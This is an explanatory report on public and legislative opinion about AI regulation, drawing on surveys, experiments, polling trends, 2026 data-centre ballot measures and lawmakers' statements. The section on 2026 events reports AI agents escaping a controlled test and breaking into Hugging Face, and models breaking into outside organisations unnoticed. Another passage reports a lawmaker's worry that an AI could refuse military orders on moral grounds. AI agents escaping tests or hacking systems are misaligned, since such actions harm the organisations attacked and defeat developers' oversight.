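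People might answer differently if rules made a chatbot they use every day more expensive, or delayed a medical tool they were waiting for. The experiment by Magistro and colleagues gives some reason to expect this, because prices mattered to participants at least as much as jobs did. None of the polls described here stated a price. A pollster could include one by asking people to choose between a law that requires outside safety tests and adds $5 a month to a chatbot subscription, and a law that requires no tests and adds nothing.

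## Which rules do people prefer, and who wants them most?

When people compare AI rules, most prefer ones that protect their safety over ones that promote innovation. They care much less about whether governments or companies write the rules. People who see AI as risky or know more about it are more likely to want regulation. Party, age and fear of job loss are linked to support for regulation in some studies but not in others.

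### A choice between two proposals

The broadest evidence comes from a conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The participants were volunteers from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

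Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Every proposal had three features, which the researchers varied at random. One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
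| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

Participants picked the proposal they preferred, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

A proposal's purpose affected people's choices by far the most. People chose 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. These figures include the roughly three in seven pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time. Government rules had an advantage of only three percentage points over rules from firms, and international rules had the same advantage over national ones.

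Even the least-liked combination (innovation, firms, national) was on the supportive side of the scale. The ratings imply an average of about 4.5 for it, compared with about 4.8 for the best-liked combination (safety, government, international).

Many participants seem to have chosen casually. About 39% failed a check that they had read a question to the end, and people picked the first proposal 56% of the time, regardless of its content. Being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. The order was random, so this doesn't bias the results. Preferences were also slightly stronger among the people who passed the check.

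The experiment has two bigger limitations. Nobody had to give up anything concrete for safety, such as a cheaper product. None of the three fields involved developing advanced AI, so a preference for safety in police face recognition may not extend to rules for training the most capable systems.

### Differences between countries and fields

The preference for safety was strong in Europe and the United States but weak in China and India. The table shows average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people picked a proposal. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

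| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | 5.3 | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | 5.4 | +17 | +3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 5.1 | +14 | −3* | +7 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | 4.8 | +3* | +2* | +5 |
| China | 5.6 | +1* | +10 | −4 |

People in China agreed most that AI requires regulation but hardly cared whether its purpose was safety or innovation, so wanting regulation evidently doesn't always mean wanting protection from AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give economic growth a higher priority. The Indian result is also imprecise, because few people with little education took part and the weighting made some of them count as much as 17 average participants. Without the weights, the preference for safety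 was significant in both countries.

The preference for government was strongest in China and absent in Brazil, India and South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research suggesting that people turn to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technologies. Some people in China may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they would prefer rules made by someone other than the government.

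The two leading AI powers were the only countries where people did not prefer international rules. This weakens the hope that public opinion will push them towards an agreement, although Americans were indifferent rather than opposed.

Safety mattered about equally in all three fields, adding 12 points in the workplace and in policing and 14 in warfare. Other preferences varied more. People favoured government rules in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace, where companies are the main users of AI. International rules had an advantage of five points in warfare and about two in the other fields, perhaps because a country that bans a weapon can still be attacked with it.

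The preference for government also depended on the order of the questions. It was four points stronger in the second field people judged than in the first, and three points stronger in the third, which implies almost no preference at the start. People may have formed this opinion while answering. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order, so it is probably firmer.

### What Americans want rules to do

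American surveys suggest that people particularly want to know when AI is used to evaluate them and to have a person make the final decision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey in which 76% said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants. About as many said the same of companies that use AI to make decisions about customers and schools that use it to evaluate students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these requirements.

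A Johns Hopkins University survey of more than 2,000 people in spring 2026 found wide support for "right to a human" laws, which would entitle people to deal with a person instead of an AI system. Such laws would protect people from a bad automated decision about a loan or a job, but would do little about a system that escapes its developers' control.

In the University of Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, people chose five principles that should guide AI research and development. Safety, transparency and accountability were among the favourites. About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, while 50% disagreed, and 61% supported research involving AI. The report contains no question about support for regulation, so it doesn't show whether people want laws to enforce the principles they chose.

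### Who wants regulation most

Before their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. They estimated how each personal characteristic was related to the answer, holding the others constant. The table shows the estimated differences in scale points.

| People who | Compared with people who | Difference |
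|---|---|---|
| See AI as a risk | See AI as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| See AI as neither | See AI as an opportunity | −0.21 |
| Answered all three knowledge questions correctly | Got at least one wrong | +0.26 |
| Are 65 or older | Are under 35 | +0.60 |
| Have high education | Have low education | +0.66 |
| Have high income | Have low income | +0.62 |

Gender, occupation, left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with support for regulation. The model, which also accounts for country, explains only about 15% of the variation in people's answers. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this analysis in advance, so its results are more tentative than those of the experiment.

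People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation least. Even those who saw mostly opportunity supported it more, so indifference may be a bigger obstacle to demand for regulation than enthusiasm is.

The people who most want AI regulation aren't always the ones who most want it to put safety first. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Their preference for government over firms was stronger by a similar margin. Asking people only whether AI needs regulation would not reveal this difference.

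Above a certain level, more worry about AI doesn't seem to mean more demand for regulation. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted the American adults in Pew's August 2024 survey into four groups by their views of AI. In the most alarmed group, most people were "extremely" concerned about every risk the survey asked about, and 67% thought regulation didn't go far enough. So did 65% of the next group, who were mostly "very" concerned, and 44% of the "moderate skeptics", who were mostly "somewhat" concerned. Campaigners may therefore gain little extra support for regulation by frightening people who are already very concerned.

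### What a Bayesian network adds

Cremaschi and colleagues studied how people's opinions about AI and regulation relate to each other, using a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over in Germany. The polling firm forsa conducted the survey for the federal government in June 2023. About 90% of respondents said there should be legal requirements for AI.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which survey answers help to predict others. Each point is a question, and an arrow means that one answer helps to predict another directly, not just through answers to other questions. The software looked for a diagram that fitted the data well without too many arrows. It repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and the final diagram includes the arrows that appeared often enough.

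Part of the German network is a chain that runs from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable, through people's view of the European Union's planned AI rules, to support for legal requirements. For these three answers, the model multiplies three probabilities:

P(fear, view, support) = P(fear) × P(view | fear) × P(support | view)

P(view | fear) is the probability that someone holds a certain view of the EU rules, given how much they fear losing control of AI. No arrow runs directly from fear to support, so fear can change predicted support only by changing that view. Among the most fearful people, 48% called the rules not strict enough, compared with 17% of the least fearful. But people who called the rules appropriate supported legal requirements almost as often as those who called them not strict enough. Multiplying the probabilities and ignoring the other arrows gives predicted support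 of 91% among the most fearful people and 88% among the least fearful.

Three answers were directly linked to support for legal requirements:

| Answer | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| EU rules are not strict enough | 93% |
| EU rules are appropriate | 92% |
| Don't know about the EU rules | 88% |
| EU rules are too strict | 73% |
| Would vote for a party on the left | 94% |
| Would vote for a party on the right | 88% |
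| Other, including non-voters | 84% |
| Recently saw or heard something about AI in the media | 92% |
| Did not | 82% |

Cremaschi and colleagues report that views of the EU rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support, voting intention 13.4% and media exposure 12.3%. These figures seem to describe variation in the model's predictions, not in people's answers. The probabilities in the table imply that views of the EU rules account for less than 5% of the variation in who said yes. Those views were also based on little knowledge, since only 23% of people had already heard of the planned EU regulation.

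The network can't show what causes support for regulation, because all the answers come from one survey and nobody can tell which opinion came first. Someone who thinks the EU rules are too strict may oppose legal requirements for that reason, or may dislike regulation in general and therefore call any rules too strict. The arrows don't settle this, because a chain often fits the data equally well when it runs the other way. The researchers also ruled out some directions beforehand. For example, they assumed, reasonably, that opinions about AI don't influence how people vote.

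### Job fears, party and age

Fear of job loss somewhat affects what people want from politicians, but it is less clear that it makes them want rules for AI. In CBS News's September survey, people who wanted the government to restrict AI had stronger fears about jobs. In Battiston and colleagues' three-country experiment, a pessimistic statement about jobs made people more likely to want political action but had only a weak effect on support for regulation. In the German network, people who named job losses as a risk of AI were hardly more likely than other worried people to want legal requirements.

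The seven-country study is also inconclusive. It found no difference in support between occupations, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as a sign that worries about jobs are widely shared. But occupation is a poor measure of fear, and people who expected AI at work to affect them badly did prefer safety over innovation more strongly.

Democrats and Republicans differ more when pollsters ask them to judge the government. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. But Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to tell the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. In an October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

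The party in power may partly explain this. In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Rafe and colleagues found Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to belong to the most alarmed group, after controlling for ideology and other traits. The difference was barely significant, and question wording could also explain some of the contrast with 2026. Party seems to matter less outside the United States. The left-right gap in Germany was about seven points, and ideology made no clear difference in the seven-country study, though that study measured views on income equality, public ownership and welfare, not party loyalty.

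Younger people tend to worry about AI at least as much as older people, but older people tend to support regulation more. Pew's surveys show that young Americans have caught up with older Americans in concern about AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Yet older people supported regulation more in the seven-country study, and older US voters in Fox News' May poll were more likely to put protecting the public before innovation. Older people may be quicker to turn to the government, or younger people may have more to lose if rules restrict tools they use. Age hardly mattered in the German network.

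Rafe and colleagues could predict only slightly better than chance which of the four groups an American belonged to, even when they combined age, gender, party, ideology, race, income and several other characteristics.

### Use and knowledge

Frequent use of AI doesn't turn people against regulation. In the Johns Hopkins survey, frequent users also wanted rules, and Rutgers University found that worry isn't limited to people who avoid the technology. A person can like a product and still want someone to check that it is safe. There is little evidence from other countries. The British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues showed that using AI improved people's opinion of it, but that doesn't necessarily mean they wanted less regulation.

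In the seven-country study, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, though the knowledge test was basic. One of its three questions asked people to pick the company known for developing AI from a list of Anthropic, a shipping company, a mining company and an insurer. Only about 23% answered all three correctly. This group preferred government over firms more strongly than others did, but preferred safety over innovation about as strongly.

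German respondents' support for legal requirements barely varied with their interest in AI or how well informed they felt. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the seven-country result, since feeling informed is different from passing a quiz. When 90% of people already say yes, there is also little room for knowledge to raise support further. The seven-country estimate is an average, so it doesn't show that knowledge is linked to support in each country. Neither study shows that teaching people about AI would make them want more regulation, because people who already want it may read more about the subject.

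### Why distrust can cut both ways

Distrust of technology companies gives people a reason to want someone else in control, and CBS News found that it increases demand for government limits on AI. But people who distrust companies often distrust governments too. In the seven-country study, the correlation between trust in the two was 0.44. People who think AI companies cut corners may expect little from a new law because they also think the regulator is incompetent or takes orders from those companies.

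Trust had no clear relationship with support for regulation across the seven countries, perhaps because Lundgren and Tallberg's question didn't specify who would do the regulating. A person who trusts companies could agree that AI requires regulation and expect the companies to provide it. This explanation is more likely than these two effects cancelling out, because among people with similar trust in government, those who distrusted firms still didn't support regulation more.

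Trust mattered more when people chose who should write the rules. People with more confidence in their government preferred government rules more strongly, and those with more confidence in technology companies preferred them less strongly. Even the people who trusted companies most slightly preferred government rules. In most of the seven countries, people trusted technology companies more than they trusted their government, particularly in India and South Africa. That may help explain why people in those two countries didn't clearly prefer government rules.

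Americans express distrust of companies and doubt about the politicians who would have to restrain them. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. People with such doubts may still want regulation. In Germany, those who thought the EU's plans were too weak were the most likely to want legal requirements.

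Some people might prefer a controller that is neither the government nor a company, such as independent auditors or the courts. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment can't show how many, because its only options were governments and technology firms.

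## Did AI incidents and data centres raise the demand for rules?

The AI incidents and warnings of 2026 seem to have changed Americans' views of AI very little, and polls can't show whether these events increased the demand for regulation. Data centres had a clearer effect. On 3 November, voters backed limits on them in about 40 local votes, although the limits cover electricity, land and building approvals rather than what AI systems may do.

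### What focusing events do

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near-harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects reach the US government's agenda. He argued that a crisis rarely puts a subject there by itself. It has more effect if it confirms a worry people already had, or if similar events soon follow. For a law to result, someone must also have a remedy ready and the political mood must be favourable. Kingdon called the short periods when all these conditions are met "policy windows".

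Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares several kinds of disaster. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that worse harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Such events tend to draw more attention when the damage is easy to see and an organised group is ready to make use of them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the public saw pictures of oil-covered birds, environmental groups campaigned for stricter rules, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did little visible damage, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power could draw opposite lessons from it.

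By these standards, an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers is a weak focusing event. The break-in is sudden and suggests that worse could follow, but most people lose nothing and there is nothing to photograph, so it should draw only some extra attention. Birkland's theory is also about attention rather than opinion. He relied on news coverage and congressional hearings, so a poll in which people's views stayed the same wouldn't refute the theory.

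### What the public learned in 2026

In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI later said that its AI agents had done it after escaping from a controlled test. At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed another incident.

September's AI news was mostly about warnings. A researcher left Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, agreed with them, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Most Americans said they had followed this news. They also heard the opposite view from Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH.

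The incidents and the warnings came so close together that a poll taken in October can't separate their effects.

### Opinion before and after

The most useful comparison is between two Reuters/Ipsos surveys 14 months apart. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes the second, which ended on 5 October 2026. Of the 3,526 registered voters it included, 62% said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The table shows this result and those for three other questions that pollsters repeated.

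| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| The US government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |

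Reuters found hardly any change among voters in the share who feared for the future of humankind. The 62% in the first row covers only registered voters, while the 58% that Government Technology reports for August 2025 covers all adults, so the four-point difference is not evidence of an increase.

Quinnipiac University calls its result "little changed". Given the sizes of the two samples, a true increase of more than two or three points is unlikely. The three-point rise in the third row could easily be chance, because the September survey had only 1,277 respondents. The earlier figure in that row dates from August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the rise shows at most the effect of the September warnings.

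Only the answers about military strikes clearly changed. The eight-point shift is too large to be chance in surveys of this size, but the summer's incidents are not the most likely cause, since none of them involved weapons. The United States had gone to war with Iran in February, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute that the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes as being about surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Either event could have made voters think harder about who chooses military targets.

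YouGov found a larger change over a longer period, a rise since 2023 in the share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity. The summer's incidents may explain some of this rise. But more than a year before the break-in, YouGov (2025) had already found worry about extinction growing among Americans as a whole. Conservatives were also no more worried in 2026 than in 2023, though they should have reacted at least a little if the incidents alone had driven the change.

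One reason for the small effect may be that most people already believed what the incidents seemed to show. Six months after ChatGPT appeared, six in ten Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The wording was different, so this poll isn't part of the same series, but it shows that the belief is not new. In August 2025, 67% expected AI to have consequences that people could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). News of agents escaping from a test may have confirmed these people's opinion without changing their answer to a pollster. The September warnings also came from people most of the public doesn't trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

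It is harder to tell whether the demand for rules rose. In August 2025, 68% of respondents told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI to keep the public safe. In October 2026, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters told the same firm they supported stricter regulation. These questions differ too much to show a trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same question twice in 2026, but its second survey ended in July, around the time the break-in became public. A third survey could show whether demand has risen since then.

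Support was also so high beforehand that it had little room to grow. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Gallup had found almost as much support in 2025 for keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

Support for a slowdown had more room to grow, but September's figures depend mainly on how the question was asked. In the Politico poll, taken in the three days after Dario Amodei published his essay, 48% wanted a pause in AI development and 31% opposed one. The Straits Times reports that in that month's Reuters/Ipsos survey, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose slowing down. Americans clearly leaned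 towards caution that month, but they had in earlier polls too.

The November exit polls also don't show whether the events changed opinion, because they measured it only once, afterwards. In Ohio, for example, 58% of voters thought AI would hurt society, according to the Cato Institute, but the poll doesn't show what the same voters would have said in June.

### Why people oppose data centres

Opposition to data centres grew quickly without any single dramatic event. Annenberg had already measured a sharp rise in local opposition by early summer, before most of the news about rogue agents. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), 75% opposed data centres in their own community. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds opposed building more of them anywhere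 in the country. Support for government limits on construction was lower, at 56% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

The exit polls asked voters about having a data centre built in their community. CBS News reports large majorities against it nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. In the states it examined, most voters in cities, suburbs and rural areas were opposed. Most Republicans in those states were also opposed, even though they mainly voted for their own party's candidates.

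Complaints about data centres are mostly practical. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said that people on their doorsteps kept bringing up utility bills and data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Ohio, Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, found that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas were equally worried about electricity bills and an overloaded grid, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Other residents object to the noise, or to the water some centres use for cooling. Earlier in 2026, CBS News found that people worried about the environment and local resources, although more expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it.

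Some of the anger may be about costs that data centres only partly caused. Energy prices jumped after the war with Iran began, during the same months that Annenberg measured the increase in opposition. A family whose electricity bill has gone up can't easily tell how much of the increase is due to the war and how much to a new data centre outside town, and may blame the data centre because they can see it.

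### The ballot measures

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November and chose new limits or requirements in 40 cases. Other counts differ, partly because some writers published theirs before the results were complete. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites the election website Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 measures, but that covers the whole year.

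The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Its voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the town approves large industrial projects.

Several headlines exaggerated what the other places had done. The New Republic said in its headline that ten states "voted to ban" data centres, but the votes took place in towns, cities and counties. In the article, it counted at least six local bans, and most of the measures were narrower.

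| Type of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Cap on electricity demand | 25 megawatts, the usual figure in the Midwest |
| Temporary halt | 180 days, to give officials time to write new rules |
| Public consent | Officials must get voters' approval before a project goes ahead |
| Limit on water use | A ten-year ban in Kansas on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day |
| Outright ban | Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio |

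The bans were about as popular as the milder measures. They won 76% of the vote in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, puts the average vote in favour across all the local measures at 77%. They write for More Perfect Union, which campaigns against the power of large companies, but the size of the victories isn't in dispute.

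The 77% is still weak evidence of national opinion. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes, while more than 100 million Americans voted in the previous midterms. The places that voted were also not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, according to Capital B, and people are most likely to collect signatures where a project has already angered many of their neighbours.

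Ohio shows how much this matters, because it passed 21 of the 40 successful measures. The state has more than 250 data centres and plenty of cheap land for new ones. When Durkin's institute surveyed adults across Ohio in October, 55% opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions such as a cap on megawatts. These majorities were much smaller than those in the towns that held a vote. Nobody knows how the whole state would have voted, because a proposed statewide measure failed to qualify for the ballot.

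Spending doesn't seem to have helped the industry much. Data Center Resistance, an opposing group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The true ratio may have been far lower, but the companies lost almost everywhere.

### Candidates who campaigned on data centres

Some of the best-known midterm winners had attacked data centres. In Ohio, which Trump had carried three times, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50% to about 45% after calling him "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate halt to new data centres in Texas and became the first Democrat to win the state's governorship since 1990. Abdul El-Sayed, another critic of data centres, won a Senate seat in Michigan.

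Slade and colleagues found at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who had supported a national moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from the other party. But they didn't count the candidates who supported one and lost, and without that number nobody can tell whether the position helped. Democrats did well almost everywhere in November and won both chambers of Congress, so many of these candidates would probably have won anyway.

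One exit poll result suggests that the campaigns had a limited effect. In Ohio, 55% of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 56% nationally and 53% in Mississippi. If Brown's advertisements and the 21 local campaigns had made the issue much more important to voters, Ohio's figure should have been noticeably higher. Voters who gave the issue this much weight were more likely to choose Democrats, as the Cato Institute notes, but Democrats were already more critical of AI before the campaign.

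### Why a local cost mobilised people

A data centre meets most of Birkland's conditions better than a rogue AI agent does. Although it isn't sudden, it harms a particular place, and the people who live there can see and hear it. Kingdon also observed that problems can reach the agenda without a disaster, through indicators such as prices or accident rates. Electricity bills are one such indicator, and every household receives them.

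Some places already had organised groups that could take up the issue. Capital B traces much of the present movement to Memphis, where environmental groups led by Black residents had challenged pollution from a data centre belonging to Musk's company xAI. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had spent years fighting pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80% voted to restrict data centres. These residents already knew how to run a campaign, whereas few towns have an established group that works to prevent human extinction.

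People who expect AI to cause extinction don't seem much more likely than others to make it a political priority. Among the registered voters Jain surveyed, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or even zero. Either way, most of the voters who listed AI had some reason other than expecting extinction.

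Voters could also act on data centres. A town can refuse permission for a building, and in many places residents can force a vote by collecting signatures, but they can't vote on how OpenAI tests its agents. The contrast in November may therefore be due as much to what was on the ballot as to what people cared about. Judging by September's polls, a measure to slow AI development might well have passed if anyone had been able to put it to voters.

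It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most, because they all occur together. A data centre is nearer, easier to see and easier to stop than a possible catastrophe, and most residents lose little by rejecting one.

### AI regulation or a land-use dispute?

The measures themselves support the view that this was a dispute about land use. They limit electricity, water, building size and the approval process, much as a town might limit a quarry or a warehouse. None of these limits makes an AI system safer, and a company that can't build in one town can try another. When researchers asked opponents for their reasons, about twice as many mentioned the environment as a broad distrust of AI. The Cato Institute argues that local communities should make these decisions, even if they reject the projects, and criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for using the results to argue for a national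 ban.

On the other reading, people are using the one form of control over AI that they have. The exit polls showed that people who oppose a local data centre also tend to view AI negatively. The effect of the 25-megawatt cap fits this reading too, because it allows ordinary data centres but blocks the much larger ones that AI companies want. The reason for the cap, though, seems to be fear for the electricity grid. Two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, although most of them would never live near one.

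The link between opinions of AI and opinions of data centres has other possible explanations. Democrats are more negative about both, so party loyalty could account for part of it. A dispute over a noisy data centre could also turn residents against AI, rather than dislike of AI turning them against the data centre.

The best evidence that AI itself matters comes from the AI Policy Institute's June poll, in which opposition to local data centres fell sharply when the alternative included guardrails on AI and job protections. This suggests that people object to more than the noise and the bills. But the poll doesn't show whether the guardrails or the job protections changed voters' minds, and more than a third still wanted to keep data centres out.

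Both motives probably matter, in proportions that may vary from town to town. Many of the 77% who voted for local limits may have been thinking only of their electricity bills, so they should not all be counted as supporters of rules for advanced AI. They may still want such rules, since most Americans say they do when asked directly.

Developers may soon provide a better test of why residents oppose data centres. National Law Review suggests that projects will have an easier time if they pay for their own infrastructure or generate their own electricity. If opposition fades in towns where a data centre no longer threatens to raise residents' bills, the dispute was mostly about local costs. If residents still vote against it, distrust of AI becomes a more likely explanation, although researchers would first have to rule out noise and the loss of open land.

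## Do lawmakers know about the concern, and do they act on it?

Most politicians who answer surveys about AI think the government should regulate it, but many say they know too little about it. Few members of Congress talk about systems more capable than today's. Some American states have passed laws on advanced AI since 2025. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, although most voters wanted stricter rules.

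### What lawmakers say in surveys

The largest surveys of American politicians cover local officials, who have little power over AI companies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that put the same questions to elected county, city and township officials before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2022 survey received 524 complete replies and the 2023 survey received 504. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

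About half of these officials (52%) said they weren't well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, compared with 30% who said they were. Most thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. They mainly expected the same harms as the public, such as more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%).

State legislators matter more, because they have written most of America's AI laws, but very few of them answer surveys. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received 129 replies from 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who replied, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Legislators who were already interested in AI probably replied more often, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

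Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a newer poll, which 40 of the 132 members of Ohio's legislature answered in March. Most respondents used AI in their work, but they did not agree on how to regulate it or who should do so. Congressional staff have a clearer preference about who should regulate it. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the aides surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state rules.

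British members of Parliament also doubted their own knowledge of AI. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 MPs for Appraise, an AI policy network. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that hardly any thought existing regulators had the necessary skills. The 2024 general election replaced about half of the MPs, so these figures may not describe the present Parliament.

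### How often advanced AI comes up

Parliaments talk about AI more than they used to, but still not much. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for *Meeting the Coming Wave*. The share that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the search terms were deliberately broad and also covered automation.

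In speeches about what AI means for work, 55% of the responses politicians proposed were about promoting and investing in AI, 22% about regulating or restricting it, and 21% about training. Governing parties favored promotion more than opposition parties did, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology. These speeches are about jobs, so they don't show what the same politicians would say about dangerous AI systems. But they suggest that the politicians with the most power to regulate AI are more interested in promoting it.

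A rough count suggests that very few members of Congress had engaged with advanced AI by January 2026. The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. About 20 of the 535 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and the search found no substantial statement on AI from 151. Of the 21 members the post lists by name, seven worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. The post acknowledges that the scores are noisy, and politicians' public statements can differ from their beliefs, but scoring errors would have to be enormous to turn 20 members into a majority.

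Interest had begun to grow before then. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. The break-ins of 2026 added urgency. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the House asked the Speaker for hearings and pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed for months that its models had hacked outside organisations. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly.

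Lawmakers can worry about AI without worrying about losing control of it. An article republished by Rep. Min's office describes a 2026 meeting where House members discussed their fears. One asked about faked pornography, another about civil servants who give chatbots sensitive data, and a third about energy use. A Republican feared that an AI model might refuse on moral grounds to let the military use lethal force, which is close to the opposite of what many safety researchers fear.

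### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, in 2024, was the first big test of whether public support could produce a law on advanced AI. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes the bill as aimed largely at existential risk. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

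Polls before the veto gave opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found 59% to 70% of Californians in favour across three polls that summer. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. But the chamber told respondents in its question that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars. All these polls measured opinion after the pollsters had described the bill, which most voters had probably never heard of.

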